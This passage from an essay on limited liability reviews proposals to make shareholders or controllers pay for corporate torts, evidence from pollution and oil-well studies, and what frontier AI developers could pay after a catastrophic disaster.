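Fear of evasion also explains why Hansmann and Kraakman would not limit the reform to the worst offenders. If only parents that owned all of a subsidiary were liable, they would sell 5 per cent of it to the public. If the threshold were half the shares, parents would keep 49 per cent and go on controlling the company. They conclude that the rule has to cover every shareholder, though they expect shareholders of public companies to pay very rarely. In practice, the rule would mostly affect parent companies and the owners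 of small firms.

### Investors whom no court can reach

Two replies appeared in 1992. Grundfest (1992), in *The Limited Future of Unlimited Liability*, objected to the plan on the basis of how financial markets work. According to Hansmann and Kraakman (1992), in *Do the Capital Markets Compel Limited Liability*, he accepted their reasons for the sake of argument but thought the rule would change nothing, because shares in dangerous companies would move to investors from whom no one could collect. Everyone else would buy safe shares, and the two groups would trade with each other until each had much the same mix of risks as before.

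Hansmann and Kraakman respond that only the first part of this matters. If enough shareholders can still be made to pay, trading between investors helps spread the risk, and if too few can, the rule fails whether or not investors trade.

Grundfest suggested that a company could replace most of its shares with convertible bonds, which the holder can exchange for shares later. Hansmann and Kraakman answer that the company might replace 90 per cent of its shares without saving any money, because the hundreds or thousands of remaining shareholders would owe the whole excess. It would have to remove nearly all its shareholders, and a court would notice. Grundfest also imagined a fund that owns only the shares of one dangerous company and raises its money by selling bonds and options. Hansmann and Kraakman reply that a court should hold the fund's investors liable, since the fund would have no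 purpose except evasion. Small American shareholders might escape because each owes too little to be worth pursuing. To address this, Hansmann and Kraakman want federal legislation that puts all the claims in one court and makes shareholders who refuse to pay bear the cost of collection.

Hansmann and Kraakman found foreign shareholders the hardest problem, because American law cannot make a court abroad enforce a judgment. They suggested that in risky industries, such as chemicals, some minimum proportion of a company's shares, say 60 per cent, should have to belong to investors whom American courts can reach. These would be American residents, institutions with substantial assets in the United States, and well-funded investors from countries that had agreed by treaty to accept such judgments. A company could avoid the requirement by buying a very large amount of insurance. Grundfest objected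 that the requirement might break treaties that promise foreign companies equal treatment, and that foreigners could evade it by buying their shares through an American fund. Hansmann and Kraakman rejected the first point, conceded the second and added a rule to deal with it.

Each of these answers is plausible, but together they turn a simple liability rule into a system for tracking who owns American industry. Hansmann and Kraakman accepted that this would cost something, and concluded that their scheme might or might not be worth it. Grundfest had not shown that the scheme was impossible, but Hansmann and Kraakman's 1991 argument depended on the claim that a well-designed rule would be cheap to run, and that claim was now weaker.

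### Can one state act alone?

The other reply came from Janet Cooper Alexander, Grundfest's colleague. In 1991 Hansmann and Kraakman had written that any American state should be able to adopt their rule for accidents on its territory, wherever the company and its shareholders were. Alexander thought this was impractical and unconstitutional. Hansmann and Kraakman (1992), in *A Procedural Focus on Unlimited Shareholder Liability*, answer her with the example of a disaster at an invented chemical company, Union Carbicide.

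In a hypothetical case, toxic gas from a plant in Peoria, Illinois, kills 2,000 people and maims 8,000 more, causing $10bn in damages. The subsidiary that owns the plant has $20m and its parent has $5bn. Both are Delaware companies, and Delaware law protects their shareholders, but Illinois has passed a law making shareholders liable pro rata. If the Illinois law applies, the parent loses everything and its shareholders owe the remaining $5bn or so. A Massachusetts investor with a fortune of $100m would lose the $50,000 she had put into the parent and owe nearly $50,000 more. If Delaware law applies, the victims get $20m.

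Alexander thought Delaware law would govern shareholders' liability for the torts of Delaware companies, because American courts generally leave a company's internal affairs to the state that chartered it and she considered this liability an internal affair. Hansmann and Kraakman reply that internal affairs include matters such as voting and by-laws, but not harm to outsiders, such as poisoning people in Peoria. They cite two Supreme Court decisions, from 1901 and 1914, which let California apply its own pro rata rule to shareholders of companies chartered elsewhere. They had already pointed out that if the chartering state's law applied, Delaware could cap the tort liability of every company it chartered at $5,000, collect fees from companies that came for the protection, and leave other states' residents to bear the losses. Verstein has since proposed to counter that incentive by making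 states bear the costs of the limited liability they grant.

Alexander also argued that owning shares does not give an Illinois court power over someone in Massachusetts. Hansmann and Kraakman compare this investor to a widower, also in Massachusetts, whose life savings are in an oil company. Everyone agrees that an Illinois court can bankrupt that company over a spill in the state and so leave him with nothing. They see no good reason why the court's power over a shareholder should stop at exactly the sum she invested, provided she knew the rule when she bought. She also would not have to travel to Illinois to defend herself, because the company would already be defending the case.

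They admit that the law on these points was unsettled. But Alexander also described how Congress could introduce pro rata liability through a federal statute that she considered constitutional. Her objection therefore applies to a single state adopting the rule alone and does not weaken the case for a national rule.

### Liability for the people in control

Later reformers mostly stopped proposing to collect damages from every shareholder. In 2002 the law professor Nina Mendelson proposed that only shareholders with the capacity to control a company should be liable for its torts and similar breaches of statute. She argued that the usual defences of limited liability apply at most to small or passive investors. Her proposal would solve the collection problem because victims would have to pursue only a few shareholders. The others could go on diversifying under limited liability.

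Mendelson's rule leaves passive shareholders' money out of tort victims' reach, and it brings back the problem of where to set the threshold for liability. Glynn (2004), in *Beyond "Unlimiting" Shareholder Liability*, admires her criticism of limited liability but expects investors to get round the rule. Some would restructure the business so that they kept control without appearing to have it. Pension funds and other long-term investors might cut their holdings to stay below the threshold, and managers would then have fewer large shareholders monitoring them.

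Glynn would instead make a company's highest-ranking officers liable for its torts, even when they had done nothing wrong themselves. Employers are already liable for torts their employees commit at work, and he would extend that principle from the company to its top officers. Courts could do this without new legislation, which matters to him because he thinks no statute against limited liability could pass. The rule would also be hard to evade, since every company has at least one person who runs it.

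Hansmann and Kraakman rejected this kind of liability in 1991. They argued that officers without enough insurance would spend too much on safety or, more probably, resign. If the possible damages far exceeded an officer's own wealth, he might instead ask for a very high salary and ignore the risk. Glynn responds to the worry about excessive caution that top executives have become richer, more mobile and more willing to take risks. That does not help with a disaster costing billions, because an officer becomes judgment-proof just as the company does, but at a much lower level of damages.

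In 2026 LoPucki proposed a federal law on controller liability. AI comes first in his list of technologies that could cause ever larger disasters, ahead of cyber-warfare and virus laboratories. He predicts that the companies doing such work will be set up so that they cannot pay for the damage. Unlike Mendelson's rule, his applies to people who actually control a company, whether or not they own shares, and not to shareholders who merely could control it. It also places liability on whoever controlled the company at the time of the wrongful act, so controllers cannot escape it by selling the company before the harm appears, as shareholders often could under Hansmann and Kraakman's rule.

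LoPucki also answers Grundfest's point about foreign investors. He would require controllers anywhere in the world to accept the authority of American courts before their companies could do business in the United States. Anyone who left a judgment unpaid could no longer do business in the country, and governments that shielded such people would face diplomatic sanctions. The threat works best on controllers who have the money and want to keep the American market, and it can't recover anything more from those who have already lost everything to the victims.

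The example of the $10bn company shows what victims gain and lose when only the controller is liable. Suppose a founder controls the company, owns 20 per cent of it, and has another $20bn elsewhere. Mutual funds own the rest, and their investors could easily pay if they were liable. The disaster does $100bn of harm, so $90bn remains unpaid after the company's $10bn is used up. Assume that the controller owes the full $90bn and that victims can collect everything a liable person has.

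| | Limited liability | Pro rata liability | Controller liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder's loss in a disaster, including her shares | $2bn | $20bn | $22bn |
| What the precautions save her in a year | $10m | $100m | $110m |
| What the victims collect | $10bn | $100bn | $30bn |

The precautions cost the company $300m a year, and the founder's one-fifth share of that is $60m. They are not worth that much to her under limited liability, but they are under pro rata or controller liability, and by a similar margin, because she makes the decision and has a great deal to lose. Pro rata liability would also pay the victims in full if the trustee could collect from every shareholder. Controller liability leaves the victims $70bn short but usually takes only one lawsuit.

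The result depends on the founder's other wealth. If she had just $1bn outside the company, controller liability would put $3bn of her wealth at risk. The precautions would then save her only $15m a year, and she would not take them. She would have the same amount at risk under pro rata liability, since she could pay no more than that $1bn under either rule. But the funds would be liable for $72bn, which would give them reason to sell their shares or press for the precautions. LoPucki's rule removes that pressure because it lets passive investors keep limited liability.

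## Evidence on how firms behave when owners are shielded

Hansmann and Kraakman admitted in 1991 that their case depended on facts nobody had measured. A year later, Grundfest called the evidence that limited liability makes companies much more willing to take risks "hardly overwhelming". Economists have since compared what companies did before and after a court or legislature suddenly changed how much they or their owners stood to lose, though they have found only a few such cases. The most useful studies, on toxic waste and oil wells, suggest that owners respond to protection, but it is hard to say how strongly.

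### Toxic waste after *United States v. Bestfoods*

Under Superfund, a statute Congress passed in 1980, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can make the "owners or operators" of a toxic site pay to clean it up, even if the site has closed. The worst sites cost an average of $43m each to clean up. Many operators are subsidiaries, and when one runs out of money, the EPA will want to collect from its parent.

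Until 1998, the EPA's chances of recovering clean-up costs from a parent company depended on where the subsidiary's plant was. Appeals courts in some regions held a parent liable as an operator if it controlled the subsidiary, or even just had the power to. Courts in other regions made the parent pay only when they could pierce the corporate veil. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the broader tests. Since then, a parent has owed clean-up costs only if a court pierces the veil or if the parent ran the polluting site itself. It can appoint the subsidiary's directors, approve its budgets and set its general policies without becoming liable.

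The ruling gave parent companies new protection in some regions and changed little in the others. Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used this difference to test whether protection affects pollution. Using emissions that plants reported to the EPA from 1994 to 2003, they compared the change in regions where the ruling mattered with the change elsewhere. Each group of regions had about half the plants. Where a parent owned plants in both groups, they could compare those plants in the same year, so a bad year for the parent would not distort the result.

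In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection increased the toxic waste they put into the ground by 5 to 9 per cent relative to the others. For subsidiaries of publicly traded parents the increase was about 17 per cent. The increase was similar for chemicals known to harm people and for other chemicals. Akey and Appel found no increase at plants without a parent company, which the ruling should not have affected.

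Output and employment at the plants hardly changed, so higher production does not explain the increase in pollution. But the plants made 15 to 17 per cent fewer of the changes to equipment and processes that reduce waste. This reduction in care is what Shavell's model predicts. The increase in pollution was concentrated in subsidiaries closer to insolvency, where a parent's protection from liability is most likely to matter.

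Akey and Appel's results also bear on whether managers care about their shareholders' liability, which Hansmann and Kraakman had to leave partly open. The extra pollution came mainly from firms whose executives gain when the share price becomes more volatile, as holders of stock options do, so those executives seem to have acted on the change in the parent's risk.

Another federal statute, which regulates how working plants dispose of their waste, was in force throughout. *Deprogramming Corporations* (Pargendler 2026) criticizes company-law scholars for leaving harm to outsiders to other branches of law, such as environmental law. In this case, the environmental rules did not fully make up for the parent companies' reduced liability.

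### What the 5 to 9 per cent measures

Nearly 85 per cent of the records in Akey and Appel's data show no ground pollution, while a few plants release enormous amounts. Akey and Appel used the natural logarithm of one plus the number of pounds to stop those few from dominating the result. The 5 to 9 per cent is the increase in the average of that logarithm, not in the pounds of waste released.

The logarithm gives small changes near zero a lot of weight. A plant whose waste rises from zero to 10 pounds counts about three and a half times as much as one whose waste rises from 10,000 to 20,000 pounds. If plants reported the same waste in ounces, the first plant would count more than seven times as much as the second.

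*Count (and Count-Like) Data in Finance* (Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw, 2022) shows that this method can get even the direction of an effect wrong. It compares the method with Poisson regression, which can handle zeros without the logarithm, using data from six published finance papers about patents or toxic releases. The estimates differed markedly in all six cases, and the sign reversed in three. *Non-Robustness in Log-Like Specifications* (Fitzgerald, Adema and colleagues, 2026) re-analyses 46 papers that rely on similar measures and notes that changing the units can produce a percentage effect of any size.

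Two of Akey and Appel's checks offer some reassurance. In one, they added 1,000 pounds instead of one before taking the logarithm, so that a change from zero to 10 pounds would barely affect the logged value. They report no material difference. They also found an increase among plants that were already polluting the ground before the ruling, where zeros are much less of a problem. It is therefore fairly likely that pollution rose, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

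There were also only eleven court regions, so another event in the affected ones could have produced a similar pattern. Akey and Appel still found an increase when they left out each region in turn, so no single region explains the increase.

### Oil producers who had to buy insurance

*Bestfoods* gave owners more protection. In 2001 Texas did roughly the opposite when it required oil and gas drillers to buy private insurance for damage that their own assets would not cover. Shareholders kept their limited liability, but the companies now had to pay in advance for harm whose costs they could previously have escaped through bankruptcy. Insurers charged more to drillers with poor safety records or too little money to pay for environmental damage.

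Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, compared how small and large drillers responded. The requirement should have changed little for large drillers, because they could already pay for most of the damage they might do. Small drillers might have been relying on bankruptcy to avoid paying for damage. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the study, *Risky business* (2019), small drillers broke water-protection rules noticeably less often in the two years after the change than in the two years before. Large drillers' violations did not change meaningfully.

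Many small drillers also cut production, and those with the worst environmental records left the business. Larger firms with better records took over most of the production. Some high-cost drilling stopped altogether, and Boomhower thinks that drilling may have been doing more harm than good. In Shavell's model, a firm that cannot pay for the harm it does may take too little care and may also run a business that should not exist. The Texas drillers seem to have done both, whereas Akey and Appel found a change only in the level of care after *Bestfoods*.

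Shavell had worried that requiring firms to hold a minimum level of assets would drive out operators who could pay for the harm they were likely to do. The departures in Texas are more encouraging, since the worst polluters left. Requiring insurance is also less demanding than requiring minimum assets, because a driller pays a premium based on its risk and does not have to own enough assets to cover the worst case.

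The study's weak point is its comparison between small and large drillers. Another change in 2001 that affected small drillers more than large ones, such as a change in oil prices or in how often inspectors visited, could be mistaken for an effect of the insurance rule. The study also can't easily separate the effect of the premium's cost from the effect of insurers pressing drillers to take care. This distinction may not matter to a legislator, but it matters for Hansmann and Kraakman's proposal, because shareholders who became liable would not necessarily supervise a company as an insurer does.

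### Selling a well before it has to be plugged

Owners can also avoid a liability by selling the asset that carries it. Ringleb and Wiggins argued in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990) that the threat of very large claims encourages companies to move risky work into separate firms. Hansmann and Kraakman had a similar worry about tankers, but doubted that there were many suitable buyers.

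Oil and gas wells are a good place to look for such sales. When a well stops producing, the operator has to plug it so that it does not leak methane or contaminate groundwater. Plugging typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, and the well earns nothing afterwards. A large firm that keeps the well has to pay this cost, but if it sells to a small firm, the buyer can collect the last of the revenue and then go bankrupt.

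*Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, a 2026 working paper by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, followed hundreds of thousands of wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas from 1992 to 2023. About 8 per cent of wells change operators in a typical year. Wells that bring in little money are sold more often, usually to a smaller firm. Five years after a sale, a well that had stopped producing was 5 percentage points less likely to be plugged than one that had not changed hands.

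The figures below, from a chart in NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), show how much the buyer's size affects the chance that a non-producing well has been plugged. Each figure is the approximate difference, in percentage points, from a well that a large firm kept.

| Original operator | Kept the well | Sold it to a small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Large firm | 0 | −9 |
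| Medium firm | −3 | −9 |
| Small firm | −4 | −13 |

Some of these sales may be innocent, because a small firm with lower costs can keep an old well profitable after a large firm would have closed it. Armitage and colleagues find that wells sold to small firms are more likely to stay in production, although they produce less. But across all sales, sold wells produced about as much as wells that had not changed hands, and new owners plugged fewer of the wells that had stopped producing.

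No court or legislature decided which wells changed hands, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from Texas. Owners may have sold the wells that would have been hardest to plug whoever owned them. The pattern still fits some owners selling to avoid the cost of plugging, and it suggests that Hansmann and Kraakman were too confident that willing buyers are scarce when the assets are small and standard, since the buyer of a single well doesn't have to be prepared to move to Switzerland, as Kyle McAlister was.

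### Companies whose shareholders were liable

The studies of waste and wells are mostly about companies that own other companies or operate small businesses. Evidence about ordinary investors has to come from times and places where they lacked full protection. LoPucki points out that stock markets worked before limited liability became universal. American Express once had unlimited liability, and in 1995 the economist Peter Grossman published a study of the market for its shares. So investors will buy such shares, although one company's experience can't show how many more they would have bought with limited liability.

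California offers a more direct comparison because it ended shareholders' proportionate liability in 1931. Citing a 2005 study by Mark Weinstein, Schley reports in *Is Owning Stock an Abnormally Dangerous Activity?* (2020) that share prices did not rise when the liability ended. They should have risen if it had been a serious burden.

Schley, a practising lawyer who defends limited liability, concludes that companies were not able to push their costs onto other people, because investors did not pay more for shares in companies that no longer had to answer for those costs. The same result is hard to reconcile with the view that investors need limited liability, since they should then have paid more for shares that came with it. It fits Hansmann and Kraakman's view that proportionate liability is a light burden on the owners of most companies.

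The most likely explanation is that shareholders in 1931 hardly ever expected to pay. Suppose an investor saw a one in a thousand chance each year of owing an amount equal to the value of her shares. Her expected cost would be 0.1 per cent of that value a year, so removing the liability might raise the share price by 1 or 2 per cent, which would have been hard to notice during the Depression. If the shareholders of the $10bn company with the dangerous process owed the whole $90bn excess, their expected cost would be $900m a year, or 9 per cent of the company's assets. The evidence from California doesn't show how investors would react to a cost that large.

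Share prices did react to *Bestfoods*. Akey and Appel found that in the week or two after the Supreme Court heard arguments, shares in parents with an above-average proportion of their plants in the affected regions gained about 0.8 to 1.5 per cent relative to shares in other parents. Schley's own test therefore gives the opposite result here, though not a decisive one, because prices didn't move clearly in the first day or so after the arguments or when the court announced its decision. Akey and Appel think investors had already worked out the result from the judges' questions.

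Economists have also studied American banks, whose shareholders could, until the 1930s, lose more than they had invested. Even if that rule made bankers more careful, we would learn little from that about harm to strangers, because a bank's main creditors are its depositors, who chose to trust it with their money.

Some critics of limited liability also argue from history that lawmakers meant the rule to protect shareholders from lenders and suppliers, and that it spread to tort claims without anyone thinking it through. Daniel Kahan, then a law student at Georgetown, disputed this in a paper whose abstract appears in the Legal History Blog's *Kahan on the Origins of Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (2009). He argues that judges deliberately gave people with contracts benefits that they denied to tort victims. If he is right, tort victims were already at a disadvantage under the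 old regimes, so those regimes are a poor guide to what would happen if shareholders had to pay for torts.

### An estimate of $4.3 trillion

LoPucki cites a much larger figure for the whole American economy. The law professor Michael Simkovic estimated that business owners shifted $4.3 trillion of risk and loss to third parties in 2017, about a fifth of GDP. LoPucki thinks the true figure is probably much higher.

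This figure covers all third parties, who can include lenders, suppliers and taxpayers as well as tort victims, and lenders usually charge for the risk they take. It also combines losses with risks. In the worked example, the $10bn company shifts $900m of expected harm to strangers every year, including the years in which nothing goes wrong, so a large amount of shifted risk can exist alongside very few unpaid victims. The figure therefore does not measure how much injured people failed to collect. Nor does it show how much of the risk falls on people who never agreed to bear it, which the critic of AI companies needs to know.

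### Where are the unpaid victims?

Schley calls the worry about limited liability a "phantom problem". If it were so dangerous, he says, there should be plenty of examples of companies that failed to compensate the people they injured, and he does not see them. He credits insurers, lenders and managers, who all want the company to be able to pay its debts and, by protecting their own interests, also protect anyone it might injure.

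Schley also objects to making shareholders liable because officers and directors decide how much money a company keeps available for its debts, and the owner of a few shares has almost no say. He would make a shareholder pay only if she controls that decision and is careless about it, which he thinks is roughly what veil piercing already does.

This describes a small shareholder in a public company reasonably well, but not a parent company, which can choose its subsidiary's directors and approve its spending. Akey and Appel also found that after *Bestfoods*, the proportion of subsidiaries with a credit score indicating a high risk of late payment rose by about one percentage point, against an average of 4.3 per cent. This rise should not have happened if lenders and managers were protecting potential victims as well as Schley believes.

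Large companies have also failed to pay. The EPA made Superfund claims of $4.8bn against the chemical company Lyondell, $3.6bn against Asarco and $2.1bn against Chemtura. All three filed for bankruptcy, and the EPA recovered only a fraction of that amount. The best-known case involving injured people is Johns-Manville, once the largest American asbestos manufacturer, which went bankrupt in 1982. For decades, the trust that took over its asbestos claims has paid victims only a small part of what their claims are worth.

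These are only a handful of companies, and Schley could fairly answer that most large firms pay what they owe. But the count of unpaid victims is probably too low. In the example where Walkovszky is awarded $100,000 but can collect only $15,000, it would make sense for him to settle for about $15,000 and avoid a trial. A researcher would later find a settled case and a company that had paid everything it agreed to pay. If the company had even less, Walkovszky might not find a lawyer willing to sue.

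Government agencies face the same choice. Akey and Appel suggest that the EPA may have become reluctant to pursue subsidiaries close to insolvency after *Bestfoods* because it could expect to recover less. LoPucki says that even the largest businesses increasingly put dangerous work into subsidiaries with little capital, which lets the parent still look like a company that pays its debts if a subsidiary fails.

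Some harms have no victim who could sue. When an operator leaves a well unplugged, the leaking methane slightly raises everyone's risk from climate change, and the state may eventually pay to seal the well. The United States has an estimated 2.1 million unplugged abandoned wells. Not all of them result from limited liability, but they show why counting only people with unpaid court judgments would miss part of the problem.

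### Rare disasters

Researchers can study waste and oil wells because both provide many cases every year. Disasters are rare, which makes them much harder to study. Take the company whose precautions would cut its yearly chance of a disaster from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. If researchers watched a hundred such companies that took the precautions and a hundred that did not for ten years, they would expect five disasters in the careful group and ten in the other. But about one time in eight, the careful companies would by chance have at least as many disasters as the careless ones. There are far fewer than two hundred frontier AI developers, so a comparison among them would be even less reliable.

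Akey and Appel had a milder version of this problem when they tested whether *Bestfoods* made subsidiaries more likely to go out of business. This happened to only about 0.2 per cent of plants in a year, so they extended their data to 2014 to capture more cases. The estimated effect was large, but they still could not distinguish it statistically from zero.

The effect on waste also can't simply be scaled up to catastrophes. A parent company can often afford a $43m clean-up, so making it liable gives it a strong reason to prevent one. If the harm would bankrupt the parent several times over, liability for the whole amount adds much less incentive. But a company that could cause harm on that scale also gains more from limited liability, because strangers bear more of the risk. Managers may take more care over a catastrophe than a leaking landfill because it could end their careers or kill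 them, whatever the company's assets, but they may also dismiss the risk because it has never happened. The claim that limited liability makes companies careless about catastrophes therefore still depends mainly on Shavell's reasoning, with some support from how firms treat hazards they can expect every year.

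## Harm too large to compensate, and what AI developers could pay

Shavell's reasoning applies only when a company could do more harm than it can pay for. In the third step, the critic claims this is true of frontier AI developers, several of which are now worth more than $1tn. A company that rich looks able to pay for almost any industrial accident on record. The claim therefore depends on how many people an AI disaster might kill, and on how much of the $1tn their families could collect.

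### Three ceilings

Victims can collect only up to certain limits. The lowest is the firm's ceiling, which is what its assets and insurance would yield after the disaster. The shareholders' ceiling is higher because it also includes everything else the owners have. Society's ceiling is the most a government could raise for the victims by taxing and borrowing.

Limited liability explains only the difference between what the company can pay and what the company and its shareholders could pay together. In the earlier example, the company had $10bn and its owners had $50bn elsewhere, so together they could pay at most $60bn of the $100bn loss. The other $40bn was out of reach under any rule about shareholders.

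The government might pay some of that $40bn. Trout (2024) argues in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that governments cannot credibly promise to refuse relief after a major disaster. But taxpayers fund that relief, and they had no more to do with the accident than the victims did. After a large enough disaster, most taxpayers are victims themselves. Harm is uncompensable when it exceeds what all of society could pay or when no one is left to be paid.

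### A liability of $20bn

In his later study of insurance for AI developers, Trout asked whether the main companies could meet a sudden liability of about $20bn, which he chose because it is roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. He found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay it, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Smaller firms such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. He was less sure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which owned little that creditors could sell but might have been able to raise the money from investors. xAI seemed more likely to be able to pay because it had Elon Musk's backing and a very large supercomputer.

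Trout's figures date from mid-2025, when he put Anthropic's value at about $60bn. In November 2026 Anthropic raised $81.3bn in its initial public offering. It ended its first day of trading worth about $1.75tn, counting employees' options and restricted shares, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. HeadTopics' *Anthropic Closes First Trading Day at $97.17, 17% Above IPO Price* gives $1.3tn, which apparently leaves those out. It also puts Anthropic's cash and short-term investments at about $232bn, so a $20bn liability would now take less than a tenth of them.

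OpenAI's finances are harder to check because its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, is still confidential. But it could very probably find $20bn too, since investors valued it at $1.25tn in early November, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*, and it had closed a $122bn funding round in March.

A $20bn liability is small compared with the disasters the critic has in mind. When judging safety rules, the US Department of Transportation values each death prevented at roughly $13m. Economists call this the value of a statistical life and derive it from what people will pay to reduce small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,300 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $13m to prevent one death. At that value, $20bn corresponds to about 1,500 deaths.

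Courts base damages for a death largely on the income and support the family has lost, and they usually award much less than $13m. If they awarded a tenth as much, it would take ten times as many deaths to reach any given sum. The $13m figure is still the better measure of the harm, which is what matters for deciding how much care a company should take.

Insurance would not add much to what the firm could pay. Trout expects existing policies to exclude many catastrophic losses, such as those from war-like acts or the failure of critical infrastructure. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it might not be able to insure itself adequately, and that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. By Trout's figures, all American property and casualty insurers together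 have about $1.1tn of surplus, the capital they hold beyond their expected obligations. Compensation for about 85,000 deaths would use up all of it, leaving nothing for claims from hurricanes or car accidents.

Companies write prospectuses for investors, so Anthropic's warning about insurance formally concerns what shareholders could lose. A potential victim could also read it as a warning that she may have no one to pay her. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing covers little of the risk to people other than investors and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus.

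### Why market value is not money for the victims

A company's market value is its share price multiplied by its number of shares, and investors set that price based on the profits they expect. An AI disaster could end those profits, because customers might leave and governments might order the company to switch off its models. Trout notes that AI start-ups mostly have intangible assets, such as algorithms and brands, which creditors struggle to sell, and skilled staff, who can leave. California does not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor.

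Another company's disaster could have a similar effect. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring "sweeping regulatory responses" and damage the industry's reputation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

A healthy company can turn its market value into cash by selling new shares. Investors would put up $20bn to save a business worth $1tn, because they would own part of it afterwards. But if the company owed its victims $1.3tn, the investors' money would go to the victims and the new shares would be worth nothing, so nobody would buy them. The amount the company could raise to pay victims is therefore high when claims are moderate, but falls sharply once claims exceed what the business is worth.

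Victims may not receive all of the company's cash either. HeadTopics reports that Anthropic has spending commitments of roughly $900bn, mostly for computing power. They include at least $110bn to Amazon by 2036 and up to $120.5bn to SpaceX by 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. If Anthropic went bankrupt and broke these contracts, the suppliers could claim damages, and unsecured suppliers rank equally with tort victims.

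If the suppliers claimed the full $900bn and the victims $1.3tn, the victims' share of the $232bn would be about $137bn. The suppliers would have to claim less if they could rent their computers to someone else, but that would be hard if the disaster had destroyed demand for AI. Under Hansmann and Kraakman's plan, which pays contract creditors first, the suppliers would take all $232bn and the victims would have to collect from the shareholders.

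### From 1,500 deaths to 10 million

Suppose a hypothetical developer is worth $1.4tn, within the range of current values for OpenAI and Anthropic, and has $100bn left for victims after a disaster. A court holds it liable for every death, at $13m each. The law makes shareholders liable in proportion to their holdings, and one investor owns $5,000 of the shares.

| Deaths | Damages | Unpaid by the company | What the investor owes, on top of her lost $5,000 |
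|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | $20bn | 0 | 0 |
| 100,000 | $1.3tn | $1.2tn | $4,300 |
| 550,000 | $7.15tn | $7.05tn | $25,200 |
| 10,000,000 | $130tn | $129.9tn | $464,000 |

At 1,500 deaths the company can pay from its assets and may survive, so the investor might keep her shares. The company can pay in full for up to about 7,700 deaths.

If 100,000 people died, the victims would need another $1.2tn. Hansmann and Kraakman's proposal would help most with harm on this scale. The investor would owe less than she paid for her shares, and most shareholders could afford that. Under limited liability, the victims would get less than 8 cents in the dollar. The US government could also pay the $1.2tn, which is about a quarter of what it collects in a year.

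The worst mass tort that Hansmann and Kraakman knew of, the Johns-Manville asbestos case, was well within their assumed limit of five times the company's value. The company's asbestos trust started with $1.7bn, most of the company's value, and spent it on the first 25,000 of more than 140,000 claims. The remaining claims were worth an estimated $6bn, three and a half times the original fund. The imaginary developer's liability would exceed five times its value at roughly half a million deaths.

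Without limited liability, the small investor in Hansmann and Kraakman's example would lose her whole $100,000 portfolio if about 2 million people died, even if her other investments kept their value. If every shareholder were in her position, the most they could pay together would be about $27tn. After 10 million deaths, that would cover only a fifth of what the company left unpaid, so limited liability would be responsible for only that fifth of the shortfall.

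An institution with 0.2 per cent of its money in the company would fare better, owing less than a fifth of its assets even after 10 million deaths. But the shareholders can't all be this diversified, because together they would need $700tn, more than most estimates of the world's total wealth.

Ten million deaths is a realistic number for a severe pandemic. The World Health Organization estimated that about 15 million more people than expected died in the first two years of Covid-19. At $13m each, the damages for 10 million deaths come to roughly what the world produces in a year, and the pandemic would have reduced that output. Governments could give survivors some help but could not pay anything close to the full amount.

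### What the owners stand to lose

A developer's market value is a poor guide to what victims could collect, but it matters for deterrence. If a disaster makes the developer's shares worthless, its owners lose $1.4tn, regardless of who gets the remaining cash. Trout criticizes Shavell's model for counting only a company's current assets and leaving out its expected future profits. For an AI developer, those profits are most of what the owners could lose.

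This strengthens the case for limited liability in disasters of a certain size. A disaster that killed 100,000 people would cause $1.3tn of harm, and the owners would lose about the same amount, so they have roughly as strong a financial reason to prevent it as society does. Making them pay the residual loss would help the victims a great deal but might add little useful deterrence.

Even here, the defence works only if the disaster destroys the business and the owners expect to still hold their shares when it happens. A shareholder who sells before anyone discovers a hidden danger loses nothing. A disaster that discredited AI in general would also destroy the value of rival developers, and the company responsible would probably not have to pay for that.

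If 10 million people died, the owners would stand to lose an amount equal to about 1 per cent of the harm. A company that considered only its owners' losses would not buy a precaution unless each dollar spent prevented at least $93 of expected harm. Pro rata liability would lower this threshold to about $5 if every shareholder had the $100,000 portfolio, which would be a large improvement but still well above the $1 that society would want.

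Trout doubts that inability to pay is the industry's main problem. He thinks neither Musk nor Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20bn, or even $80bn, in cash in case of a major accident. He gives more weight to the race for market share and to founders' overconfidence. He is probably right about sums of that size, which are now small for the largest developers, but liability for a pandemic would be far larger, so his example doesn't show how they would respond to it.

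### Who would pay

Some owners of AI developers hold far more than the investor with $5,000 of shares. Anthropic's employees hold about $232bn of its shares at the price of the November sale, according to a CNBC calculation that HeadTopics cites, or roughly 15 per cent of the company. Under pro rata liability they would owe about $180bn of a $1.2tn shortfall, but the disaster would have just wiped out most of their wealth, so they could pay very little of it, like the penniless hoteliers in Hansmann and Kraakman's example.

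Other technology companies and large funds could pay more. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the buyers of another $26bn of Anthropic shares at the time of the listing. It also cites an estimate that index funds will buy up to 30 per cent of the shares on offer by the end of the year. A pro rata rule would therefore make people saving for retirement pay part of the bill, though many of them never chose to invest in Anthropic.

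OpenAI began as a nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which still owns roughly 26 per cent of the company, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Wants To Go Public*. The foundation would owe $312bn of a $1.2tn shortfall, but most of its wealth is its OpenAI stake. The investors more likely to be able to pay include Amazon, which committed $50bn to OpenAI this year, and Nvidia and SoftBank, which committed $30bn each.

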